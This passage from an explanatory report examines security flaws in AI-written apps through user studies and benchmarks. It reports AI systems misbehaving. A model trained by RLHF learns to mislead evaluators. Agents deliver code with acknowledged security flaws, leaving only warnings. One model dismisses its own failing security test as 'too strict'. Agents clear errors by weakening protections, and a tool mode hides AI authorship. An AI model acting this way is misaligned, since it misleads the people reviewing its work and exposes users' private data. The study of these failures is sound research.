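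The team detected AI involvement in 78 of 46,831 vulnerabilities, less than 0.2%, but Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, estimates that the true number is 5 to 10 times higher. Zhao explains in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that many of the remaining cases may involve AI that the team could not detect. For example, OpenClaw appears to be heavily vibe-coded and has more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 because most traces of AI had disappeared from the project. Xie (2026), in *VibeGuard*, notes that Claude Code can also remove such traces by design, with an "undercover mode" that leaves the AI's name out of the changes it saves.

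Even a perfect version of this count would miss most vibe-coded apps. People normally apply for a CVE number when a flaw affects software that others install or build on. If Ben reported the leak in the booking app, the therapist might fix it, but she probably wouldn't apply for a CVE number.

The radar can also make vibe coding look worse than it is. The count may rise only because AI writes more code or more people search that code for flaws, and the radar has no figure for how much AI-written code is in use. A few projects can dominate the list. In March, OpenClaw accounted for five of the ten most recent entries on the radar's page. An AI model, GPT-5.4, verified all ten, and the lab warns that its results may contain errors.

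The entries also cover much more than vibe coding in the narrow sense. One is a flaw in an encryption library that can be exploited only with physical access to a chip and carefully timed electrical disturbances. The people who maintain such software can usually read its code. The radar therefore shows that AI-written flaws reach widely used software, but it cannot provide a rate of such flaws for people like the therapist.

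### Whether human programmers do better

Human-written web apps have security flaws too, and the 91% rate would be less damning if they were about as bad. Deng and colleagues did not audit any for comparison. They do cite reference figures from OWASP, which found broken access control in 3.74% of applications, against 64% in their own sample. They warn against comparing the figures directly because the two datasets cover different software and use different detection methods. The study's four AI audits and expert review would probably find far more flaws in human-written apps than routine testing does.

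The most quoted direct comparison comes from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so gains customers when people worry about AI-written code. Xie reports that the company's December 2025 analysis of 470 pull requests found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human-written code. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, the ratio was 2.74. These differences are modest, and many of the issues may have nothing to do with security. People may also give AI larger or different kinds of changes than they write themselves.

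Another vendor, Apiiro, found a larger gap. According to TechTarget, it reported that developers using AI shipped code three to four times faster but produced security findings at about ten times the rate. If both numbers are per unit of time, AI-assisted code had roughly three times as many findings for the same amount of code, and the rest of the increase came from the extra code. The total matters as well as the rate to people whose data is at risk, because a team that writes three times as much code with the same number of mistakes per line will publish three times as many mistakes.

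Laboratory tests give only limited evidence of how many flaws reach users. Xie cites Veracode, a company that sells security testing, which found security flaws in 45% of the code that language models wrote for 80 test tasks. An earlier academic study found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code GitHub Copilot wrote in security-sensitive situations. Neither percentage shows how often human programmers would have failed at the same tasks, and situations chosen for their security risks should produce more flaws than ordinary work. Jha and colleagues also cite research in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code, but those developers worked alongside the AI rather than handing it the whole job.

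The Linux programs that agents recreated under expert direction crashed or hung less often than the human-written versions. But skilled teams also publish flaws when agents write their code. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code because a packaging rule was missing or incomplete. Xie treats this as a failure of vibe coding, since the tool's lead developer had earlier said that Claude Code wrote all of his contributions to it. People often make packaging mistakes too, and there is no public evidence that an AI wrote the faulty rule. Still, the incident resembles the therapist's problem, because the program worked but its package included something that should have been left out, and Xie argues that people rarely tell an AI what to exclude when they tell it what to build.

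A fair comparison would require running the same audit on human-written apps of similar size and purpose, without telling the reviewers which apps people had written. This would not be especially difficult, since the AI stages took about 128 hours of computing time for all 200 apps, although experts would again have to confirm the results by hand.

Even then, for some people it would be more useful to compare vibe-coded apps with the commercial products they replace than with the work of an average programmer. The therapist was never going to hire a programmer. Without an app-building service, she would probably have subscribed to a booking system that many other practices use.

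## Whether people notice defects when they look for them

The audit of 200 apps counted flaws in finished code, but it could not show whether the builders had looked for flaws before they published. Perhaps most of them never looked, in which case a warning or the threat of a fine might change that. Urging them to be careful will achieve little if they looked, found nothing and published in good faith. Several experiments help to separate these explanations by asking people to judge faulty work and counting the flaws they find.

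### Paying non-programmers to find mistakes

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited ten marketing and sales professionals who had never worked in programming or data science. A language model had answered eight questions about 27 weeks of sales data from an invented television company, such as why sales peaked on certain dates. The model wrote and ran code to get each answer, but the participants saw only a plain-language explanation of its method and results. The researchers had corrected any explanations that did not match the code.

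Virk and Liu gave participants good reasons to look for defects. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI's work often contained mistakes, some hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before criticizing it. The three best earned a \$6 bonus on top of the \$8 base pay.

They found flaws, many of them technical, so their lack of training did not stop them from criticizing technical work. But they did not find any flaw consistently, and each of the ten missed some that Virk and Liu considered safety-critical, meaning flaws that could lead to a bad business decision.

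Some of the flaws that participants missed could be noticed without technical knowledge. When the AI looked for the mix of prices and advertising that would maximize sales, it considered only amounts the company had tried before. Nobody pointed out that this ruled out the obvious idea of spending more on advertising than ever before. Most participants also accepted an explanation of the sales peaks that ignored seasonal effects, although they worked in marketing or sales.

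They were better at spotting faulty reasoning than at spotting omissions. When the AI chose new variables to help predict sales, nobody named one that it had left out. This is discouraging for the therapist, because the fault in her app is an omission. If she read an accurate explanation of her server's code, she would learn that it finds the requested record and sends it, but she would have to notice that it doesn't check who is asking.

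Ten people is a small sample, and the model, Llama-3.1-70B, is old. A newer model would make different mistakes, which might be easier or harder to notice. Some of the flaws were more like missed improvements than errors, so we should not expect everyone to report them. The participants could only read, whereas the therapist can at least try out her app. Still, carelessness does not explain their results well.

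### What programmers did before they accepted a silent defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what people did before they accepted an agent's code. All 36 participants knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, such as working out what club members owed after refunds.

The researchers controlled whether the agent's first attempt was right. The code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it contained a silent defect, one that the task's automatic checks did not catch. In the remaining two it failed those checks, and a comment described the problem to the participant. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could not hand over a task until the code passed its checks, but they knew the checks covered only basic functions.

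| Agent's first attempt | Automatic checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Passed | Nothing to detect |
| Silent defect | Passed | Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects (39%) |
| Visible failure | Failed | Participants readily noticed the fault, but the design gives no comparable rate |

The silent defect in the billing task was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance was zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

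Dissanayake and colleagues traced how each of the 71 attempts ended.

| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible problem that was not the real one | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
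| The participant tested for the right problem and fixed the defect | 26 |
| The participant fixed the defect in some other way | 2 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, the participant had done some extra checking. The checks were usually too general, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. A few participants tested for a specific problem but chose the wrong one. Others had the faulty result in front of them but did not realize what it meant.

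Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they first produced evidence of it, and in 2 of the 36 where they did not. The hardest part was therefore working out what to test, although the people who thought of the right test may have been better programmers anyway. One participant succeeded by noticing that "the supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior" and then testing it.

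The 39% rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a scheduling task, where the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. The tasks were also artificial, and one participant said they checked less because the stakes felt low.

These programmers had an easier job than the therapist in one respect, because each task came with a written list of requirements. She has no list that mentions access to records. The earlier calculation assumed that she catches 5% of hidden defects, and their rate of 39% with such a list is not a reason to raise that figure much.

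### How much an approval is worth

Participants who missed a silent defect were usually confident in their work. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect. People may therefore have some idea when they have hurried, even if they feel sure of the result. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

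In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem when people judge only a single statement. They showed short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, to 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. Some researchers hope that people will review assertions instead of the full code, because they are much shorter.

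The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were about equally confident in both cases. For a function that listed the items two lists had in common, without repeats, 92% recognized the correct assertion, but only 10% recognized that an assertion that mishandled repeated items was incorrect.

These rates allow a rough calculation of what a programmer's approval is worth. Suppose that 80% of a model's assertions are correct, an invented figure. The programmers would approve 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones, so the share of approved assertions that are correct would be

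$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.74}{0.80 \times 0.74 + 0.20 \times 0.51} \approx 0.85$$

Their review would raise the share of correct assertions from 80% to 85%, but they would also reject about a quarter of the correct ones.

The same example exposes a weakness in a measure that Wang and colleagues propose for coding agents. They define verifiability as the expected agreement between a person's verdict $s_H$ and the correct verdict $y^*$:

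$$V = \mathbb{E}[A(s_H, y^*)]$$

If $A$ is 1 when the verdicts match and 0 when they do not, the programmers in this example would average 0.69. Someone who approved everything without looking would average 0.80, because most of the assertions are correct. A useful test of supervision must therefore separately measure how often people catch the incorrect assertions.

An early experiment on AI and security also found misplaced confidence. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, small programming tasks with security risks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 worked without it. Those with the assistant wrote insecure answers more often on four of the five tasks the researchers analysed, and were more likely to believe their answers were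 secure.

Other research from that period is less alarming. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes an experiment in C in which AI suggestions led to only 10% more security bugs. It also cites a 2023 replication study in which the share of insecure AI suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. Perry and colleagues found mixed effects on their one task in C. The size of the harm in 2022 is therefore a poor guide to current tools, which write far more of the program. But the later studies of confidence used newer tools and different tasks, and they suggest that people's overconfidence did not depend on the weaknesses of one early model.

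### Training models to win approval

Supervision could also become harder if AI developers train models on the judgments of people who miss defects. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. If people rate some wrong answers highly, the training rewards those too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people notice defects in programs written for difficult problems. Human evaluators in a pilot study typically tried only two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded a small coding model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. They then asked ten students with Python experience to judge programs from before and after this training, without saying which were which. The students had ten minutes per program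 and could run their own tests.

Evaluators approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often after its training, although the programs were correct only slightly more often. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted the wrong program 18.3 points more often.

The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. Some were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote. This resembles the earlier example of a user who removes the visible defects and leaves the hidden ones, except that here the filtering happens during training and affects everyone who uses the model.

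These results do not show that every coding agent has learned to mislead people. The model was very small by current standards, there were only ten evaluators, and the researchers chose a reward that imitated shallow checking. Rewarding a model for passing thorough tests would not encourage this particular behaviour. However, Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a reading task, where the reward came from a large collection of real users' preferences. Approval rose by 9.4 points, again with hardly any gain in correctness.

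Nobody in the experiment asked the model to deceive anyone, and the result can be explained without deception. The therapist would be in the same position if a developer trained its agent on the reactions of users like her. They would reward a working login page and would not penalize the missing access check.

### Which aids helped

After their first survey, Virk and Liu tried two ways of making the AI's work easier to judge. They recruited 18 more people and used new answers from the AI. Some answers set out the method in clearly separated steps, and others also offered two alternatives to each step. Each participant judged four answers of each kind.

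The steps seemed to help people notice one simple flaw. The AI was supposed to find the effect of choosing the best price between \$800 and \$1,200, but it tried only \$1,000. With clear steps, 8 of 9 people noticed, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. When the answer also included alternatives, only 4 of 9 noticed. These groups are very small, and even if the steps made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 would occur by chance about one time in seven (Fisher's exact test).

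On four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. Most of those flaws had little to do with the alternatives, so the extra choices may have helped by making people think harder. But participants often could not judge a choice between statistical methods, and one marketing manager wanted recommendations and visual reports instead. People like this might do better if asked what they want, as in the decision trees for stating requirements.

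Adding a comment that described each assertion in ordinary language made no overall difference to the programmers' judgments either, even when the comment was accurate. Kaufman and colleagues had expected it to help. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. Similarly, an agent might tell the therapist that clients can log in and see their own appointments, which would be true and might reassure her, but omit that they can also see everyone else's.

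Showing people their own mistakes looks more promising. Halfway through the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They chose better extra checks and were more likely to recognize the evidence when they saw it, though they did extra checks no more often. The experiment had no comparison group that continued without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

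Visible failures may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, those 11 attempts came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Across all task orders, participants fixed silent defects about equally often before and after a visible failure.

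If the effect is real, people will check the agents' work less as the agents improve, because they will see fewer of the failures that remind them to check.

The therapist would get little useful feedback, because no one tells her which hidden defects she has accepted. An app-building service could provide that feedback by running a specific attack on a private copy of her app and showing her the result. If the result were a page in Ben's account displaying another client's notes, she would not need it explained.

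### Whether expertise closes the gap

In the experiment with silent defects, beginners fixed 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. This is the direction we would expect, but the experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so frequent use of these tools does not seem to teach people how to check their output.

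The advanced programmers did better than the others but still failed to fix about 43% of the defects, in short pieces of code they were free to read. For assertions, Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience, knowledge of Python or practice at writing assertions made people more accurate. The results may differ because expertise helps most with deciding what to test, and the participants in that study already had the relevant line in front of them. Knowledge of the subject matter was not enough either, since the marketing staff overlooked seasonal sales.

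Programmers may also lose some of their advantage when an agent writes the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small browser game resembling tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited the code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own programs.

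| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent versions is in your program? | 59% correct | 96% correct |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen to the website if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give about 50% on the question in the top row, so the agent users barely recognized their own code. Not knowing what a piece of code is for would make it harder to review, though failing to recognize its exact wording may not matter much. Agent users were as good as the others at predicting how a change would affect the website, although the researchers suspect those questions may have been too easy.

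The agent produced better games in the initial task, but the two groups did about equally well when they later had to add features without it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the agent users' better starting code made up for their weaker understanding of it. The study compared the agent with a limited chatbot, not with programming without AI, and did not ask anyone to find defects. It therefore supports only the conclusion that a programmer who lets an agent write the code may have less knowledge to use when checking it.

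Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time kept more of that knowledge. They scored 78% on the questions overall, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending another request. The file-by-file group tended to be stronger programmers to begin with, so their way of reviewing may not be the cause of their higher score.

The students judged their own understanding fairly accurately. Agent users said they understood their code less well, and students' ratings in both groups tracked their scores. Yet they preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. People apparently find it easier to tell that they do not understand a program than to tell that it is wrong.

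Students with weak backgrounds submitted games about as accurate as those of stronger students when both groups used the agent, but they understood the code less well. When both groups used the chatbot, the stronger students' games were better. A client or employer who saw only the finished games made with the agent could not have told which students understood their code.

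## Whether better models, prompts and defaults remove the flaws

If the next coding agent adds the access check without being asked, the therapist will not need anyone to find that fault in her booking app. Models have improved quickly at most other parts of programming, so it is reasonable to hope that insecure vibe-coded apps are a temporary problem. Researchers have tested this by giving agents tasks that previously led to mistakes and by comparing successive models on security-sensitive tasks.

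### Another attempt at 70 old mistakes

After auditing 200 apps, Deng and colleagues picked 70 of the flaws they had found and had an agent rebuild the features containing them. For each flaw, they restored the project to its state just before the flaw appeared, then requested the feature in a new prompt that did not mention the security problem. They inspected the result by hand to see whether the same flaw or a similar one had come back.

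The baseline was a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three models in an OpenAI family, running in its ordinary harness. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. Each of the eight configurations ran three times on each of the 70 flaws, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per configuration.

| Configuration | Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
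|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 54 | 25.7% |
| Weaker model | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 26.2% |
| Hardened harness | A ready-made set of security instructions for the agent | 25 | 11.9% |
| Production prompt | A request for code that is ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Polished prompt | A request for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Self-check prompt | A request that the agent review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
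| Detailed prompt | Technical instructions on how to build the feature | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code, which anyone could do, worked best and more than halved the rate of flaws. The rate of flaws that break an unstated rule, like those in the therapist's app, fell even more, from 24.2% to 6.1%. Asking the agent to review its own work made hardly any difference.

But even 11% is a lot for an app with several places where something can go wrong. The typical vulnerable app in the audit had six flaws. Suppose an agent rebuilt six such features, and each old flaw had the same independent chance $p$ of returning. The chance that at least one returned would be

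$$1-(1-p)^6$$

About 83% of the apps would still have at least one of their old flaws at the baseline rate, and about 50% would with the production prompt, before counting any new flaws.

The experiment cannot show how often agents write insecure code in general, because every feature in it had already been built with a flaw once. For the same reason, the baseline rate of 25.7% does not mean that agents have learned to avoid three-quarters of their old mistakes. In 123 of the 560 combinations of flaw and configuration, three identical runs did not all give the same result, so some of the 70 flaws were presumably bad luck that even the original agent might have avoided on a second try.

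The three runs on each flaw also usually agreed, so they aren't independent observations. Counting each flaw once gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points on the baseline rate. Comparisons between configurations are somewhat more reliable because they use the same flaws, but the half-point difference between Terra and Sol is too small to mean anything. The larger changes, of 14 to 20 points, are harder to attribute to chance.

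The scoring also counted a run as clean if the old flaw did not recur, even if the agent introduced a different flaw or failed to build the feature properly. Nobody tested the best settings together, such as the strongest model with the hardened harness and the production prompt, so the lowest achievable rate is unknown.

Deng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are not a reliable route to security. Their data support this only for the step from the middle model to the strongest within one family, since moving from the weakest to the middle one helped a good deal. All three models also belong to the same generation, so the results in the table don't rule out that next year's agents will write secure code.

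### Technical instructions that the user does not understand

The detailed prompt did worse than the baseline on all seven kinds of flaw in the experiment. Based on the agent's records, this may be because it followed the technical instructions literally, which left less room for its own judgement about security.

Two invented requests for the booking app illustrate the problem. The therapist might write, "Let clients log in and read the notes about their own injuries." Or she might paste in a request from a tutorial, "Create an endpoint that accepts a record number, finds that record in the clients table and returns it." (An endpoint is an address on the server that answers one type of request.) The second request sounds more competent, but it describes only the first and third lines of the server's instructions and leaves out the access check, so an agent that follows it exactly will build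 the leak. From the word "own" in the first request, an agent could work out that a check is necessary.

People who cannot program have good reasons to borrow such instructions, since tutorials offer them and a chatbot will turn a plain request into a technical one. The therapist cannot tell that a borrowed instruction is incomplete, and she may feel safer for having used it. Deng and colleagues advise users not to supply technical details they do not fully understand.

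The experiment doesn't justify vague requests, because it did not test prompts like "No client can see another client's notes", which add detail about the result she wants and leave the method to the agent. The 45.7% also depends on what the researchers put in their prompts. A security engineer's detailed prompt would presumably include the check and do much better.

### Warnings in place of repairs

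The old flaw came back in 434 of the 1,680 runs. Deng and colleagues read the agents' records of those runs and found that in 90 of them (20.7%) the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code. It often left a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the flaw.

A programmer might see such a comment and act on it, but the therapist never opens the code. A warning in the chat is only a little better, because she would have to judge how serious it was at a moment when the app seemed finished.

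*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of six models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, wrote its own tests, which sometimes revealed a security problem. It then justified not fixing the problem by reasoning that "the test is too strict".

Deng and colleagues recommend that an unresolved risk should stop the agent from finishing, rather than just being noted in a comment. This seems right, but it could have prevented at most 90 of the 434 failures, lowering the overall failure rate from 25.8% to 20.5%. In the other 344 failing runs, the agent never mentioned the danger, so nothing would have triggered the block.

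The size of this gap is uncertain. The figure of 90 is too low if agents sometimes take a risk into account without writing it down. The search for acknowledged risks also covered only the runs that failed, so it doesn't show how often agents fix the risks they mention. The 90 cases may be exceptions, or agents may rarely fix such risks, in which case a mention gives little assurance.

### Scoring function and security separately

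The replay experiment used flaws from vibe-coded apps. Several benchmarks instead use flaws that human programmers made, and score each solution separately on whether it works and whether it is secure.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark called SusVibes in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* They searched open-source Python projects for features that a person had written with a vulnerability and later repaired. They removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that covered only what it should do. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another checked whether the old vulnerability was there. The best combination of model and harness used Claude 4 Sonnet. With it, 57.0% of the 186 solutions worked but only 11.8% both worked and were secure, so nearly four in five of the working solutions were insecure.

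One task was to write the function that checks a password in Django, the website framework. The agent's version worked, but it had a security flaw that ordinary use would not reveal. It answered immediately when an account had no usable password, whereas the secure version adds a delay in that case. Without the delay, an attacker can find out which usernames exist by measuring the server's response times.

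*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traced 105 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects to the changes that introduced them, then gave agents the tasks the human programmers had been working on. The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks. This figure may be slightly too low, because a solution also failed if an automatic scanner raised a new warning, and such scanners give false alarms. All the tasks concern memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, which is a different problem from the therapist's.

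These benchmarks include a task only if a human had written insecure code for it, so the human score is zero by construction and neither result shows that agents are worse than people. The low percentages measure how agents do on features that are easy to get wrong, which makes them weak evidence about the average feature. They are still good evidence that a feature working is a poor sign that it is secure.

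Wu and colleagues tested newer models on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Again, the instructions never mentioned security. The six models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced code that was also secure for only 25.1%. The researchers favoured difficult cases, which lowers the score. Several of them work on Alibaba's Qwen models. One Qwen model was among the six and also helped to write the tests, but it ranked in the middle.

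Their breakdown by type of weakness matters more for the therapist than the overall score.

| What the code had to guard against | Working and secure, all six models |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| Unsafe handling of files and their locations | 24.3% |
| Commands hidden in ordinary data | 23.9% |
| Access by people without permission | 18.3% |
| A server made to contact forbidden addresses | 2.4% |
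| Disclosure of information that should stay private | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by what each defence requires. Good programmers routinely check the length of a list, and the code contains the information they need to do so. But the code may not contain the policy on who may read a record or which details a reply should leave out. The lowest-scoring categories are small, with seven or eight vulnerabilities each, but all six models did badly on them. If this explanation is correct, models could become much better programmers and still omit the therapist's missing line, because nothing they read would include the rule that Ben may not see record 43.

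### How much a reminder helps

Wu and colleagues repeated the whole test on four of the models with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 16 points for two other models, but by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The features worked about as often as before.

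Earlier agents had responded less well. Zhao and colleagues included a general security reminder in their main test, then tried stronger hints. When they had the agent list the likely weaknesses before starting, secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Telling it the actual weakness brought secure solutions to 15.1%. The agent sometimes listed the right weakness and still wrote code that had it, but it made about seven guesses per task, so this is only weak evidence that it had recognized the risk.

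The two studies used different tasks as well as different models, so they do not prove that agents have become more responsive to reminders. Still, both the replay experiment and the newer benchmark suggest that a one-sentence reminder, which takes almost no effort to add, can prevent a large share of flaws. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) also reports that a general security instruction substantially improved the results of all three agents it tested on building the server side of an app from scratch.

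A one-sentence reminder in the prompt helps least with flaws that depend on policies the user hasn't stated. In the test by Wu and colleagues, results for disclosure of private information stayed near the bottom even with the reminder. The therapist should therefore say who may read what, as well as ask for a secure app.

### Whether the newest models have caught up

Security has not caught up with function. The best agents are improving at it, though, and some widely quoted figures hide this.

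The most pessimistic figures come from Veracode, a security-testing company. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average pass rate on its security tests at 56%, against 55% in its first report. Over the same period, models became very good at producing code that runs, and more than 95% of generated code now has correct syntax, according to the company's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). Choosing a different kind of model does not seem to help much either. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that models specialized for coding wrote no more secure code than general ones, and its *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) gives pass rates of 53% for large models and 51% for small ones.

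An average over more than 100 models, some of them several years old, would barely move even if the latest ones were excellent. But the company's summer 2026 results allow a rough check. Of 11 new models, the best passed 68% of the tests and six passed between 50% and 53%, as Veracode reports. Even if the other four had matched the leader, the average for the new models could not have exceeded

$$\frac{6 \times 53 + 5 \times 68}{11} \approx 60\%$$

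So the typical new model is little better on this test. The test consists of 80 coding tasks, which is very different from having an agent build a whole app, and Veracode sells a remedy for the problem it describes. OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, which work through a problem before writing any code, are an exception. Digitalisation World's *Why LLMs are plateauing* reports that they passed 70% or more, while a version without this step passed 52%.

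The results for the best agents look different. Endor Labs, another security company, runs a public ranking that extends SusVibes to 200 tasks. The company tells the agents to follow good security practice but not that the missing code is sensitive. The table compares three of the Anthropic models tested in the same harness, Claude Code. The last two columns are calculated from the company's scores.

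| Model | Date | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 69.8% | 10.1% | 59.7% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 59.8% | 19.0% | 40.8% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 43% |

The secure score nearly quadrupled in under seven months. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came just behind Fable 5.1. These scores are strong evidence that models are getting at least somewhat safer.

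But more than half of the newest model's working solutions are still insecure. This series gives some support to the earlier example's assumption that hidden defects decline more slowly than visible ones. Between February and September, the share of solutions that did not work fell by 58%, from 30.2% to 12.8%, while the insecure share of working solutions fell by only a third, from 86% to 57%. In September, a user who accepted every working solution would have received insecure code on half of the tasks. That is more often than in June, because many more solutions worked.

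These comparisons are rough. Endor Labs found that the same model scored very differently in another harness, so updates to Claude Code may account for some of the gain. The old vulnerabilities and their repairs are also public, so a model may have memorized the repair. Endor Labs removes such cases from the score when it detects them, but it may not detect them all. Memorization can also introduce vulnerabilities, as Wu and colleagues found when models reproduced the original project's vulnerable code from memory.

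A better average also does not help a user identify which solutions are good. Haynes calculates that Fable 5.1 produced verified secure solutions for about \$10 each, but that the same run created roughly \$7,800 worth of human review, because somebody has to read every solution to find out which are secure. The therapist cannot do that review herself, because she cannot evaluate code.

Better models may also not make existing apps secure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* tested five agents, including some that ran on the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on C and C++ projects. Every agent wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. If the therapist's app has no access checks and she asks a much better agent to add a page next year, that agent will have a bad example to follow.

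### What platforms check before an app goes live

Without waiting for better models, an app-building service could add the useful sentence about security to every request, scan each app before publication, or refuse to publish one that fails the scan.

Every Lovable project includes a free security scan before publishing, and users decide whether to act on its recommendations, according to a company spokesperson cited in TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users*. The spokesperson was responding to Taimur Khan, a security researcher who had found 16 vulnerabilities in an education app that Lovable had showcased. One was a reversed access check, which blocked logged-in users and let everyone else in. The app exposed more than 18,000 user records.

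There is little evidence of how well the scan works. In an archive that runs to September 2026, the Crissy Field study found thousands of Lovable apps that gave personal data to strangers. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that one service provider's database revealed more than 1,000 passport records. Some owners may have published before the scan existed, some may have ignored a warning, and the scan may have missed some of the faults. These explanations call for different remedies, and choosing between them requires knowing how many users see a warning and what they do next.

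A service can go further than a warning and block publication. Xie's tool VibeGuard does this when it finds problems such as passwords in the code or private files in the package. In a test on eight made-up projects, it blocked the seven with planted problems and let the clean one through. It caught every planted type of problem and raised two false alarms. Xie made both the tool and the projects, and expects the tool to miss more in real code. VibeGuard would also approve the therapist's app, because it looks for files and settings that should not be there, and the app's flaw is a missing rule in a running server.

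Blocking publication also causes problems for users. The raw AI reports in the 200-app audit contained about 56 warnings per app for about six real flaws. A service that blocked every app until someone had dealt with all the warnings would publish almost nothing and lose its customers. Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences for vibe coding rely on a model's judgement and address isolated threats, so a reliable check for a whole app may not be available soon.

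A good default could instead make the hidden defect visible. Suppose the therapist's database refused every request unless a rule allowed it. If the agent forgot the rule for client records, Ben could not open his own notes, and she would notice as soon as she tried a client account. When she asked for a repair, the agent might write a rule that lets any logged-in client read every record. The page would work again, but the leak would be back. The replay experiment suggests this danger is real. Flaws that arose when an agent cleared an error by weakening a protection returned in 13 of 27 baseline runs, the highest rate of any kind of flaw, and in 7 of 27 runs each with the production prompt and the hardened harness.

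The service would therefore have to test the repair as well. It could create two pretend clients, request one's record while logged in as the other, and repeat this before every new version goes live. This check would be much narrower than a general scan and raise fewer false alarms, and the therapist would not have to understand it.

### Who has to get it right

As quoted earlier, Lovable says that an app's creator is responsible for configuring it. Futurism reports that other platforms also answered the Red Access findings by saying that users should have secured their apps better, and that Netlify, also included in the study, did not respond.

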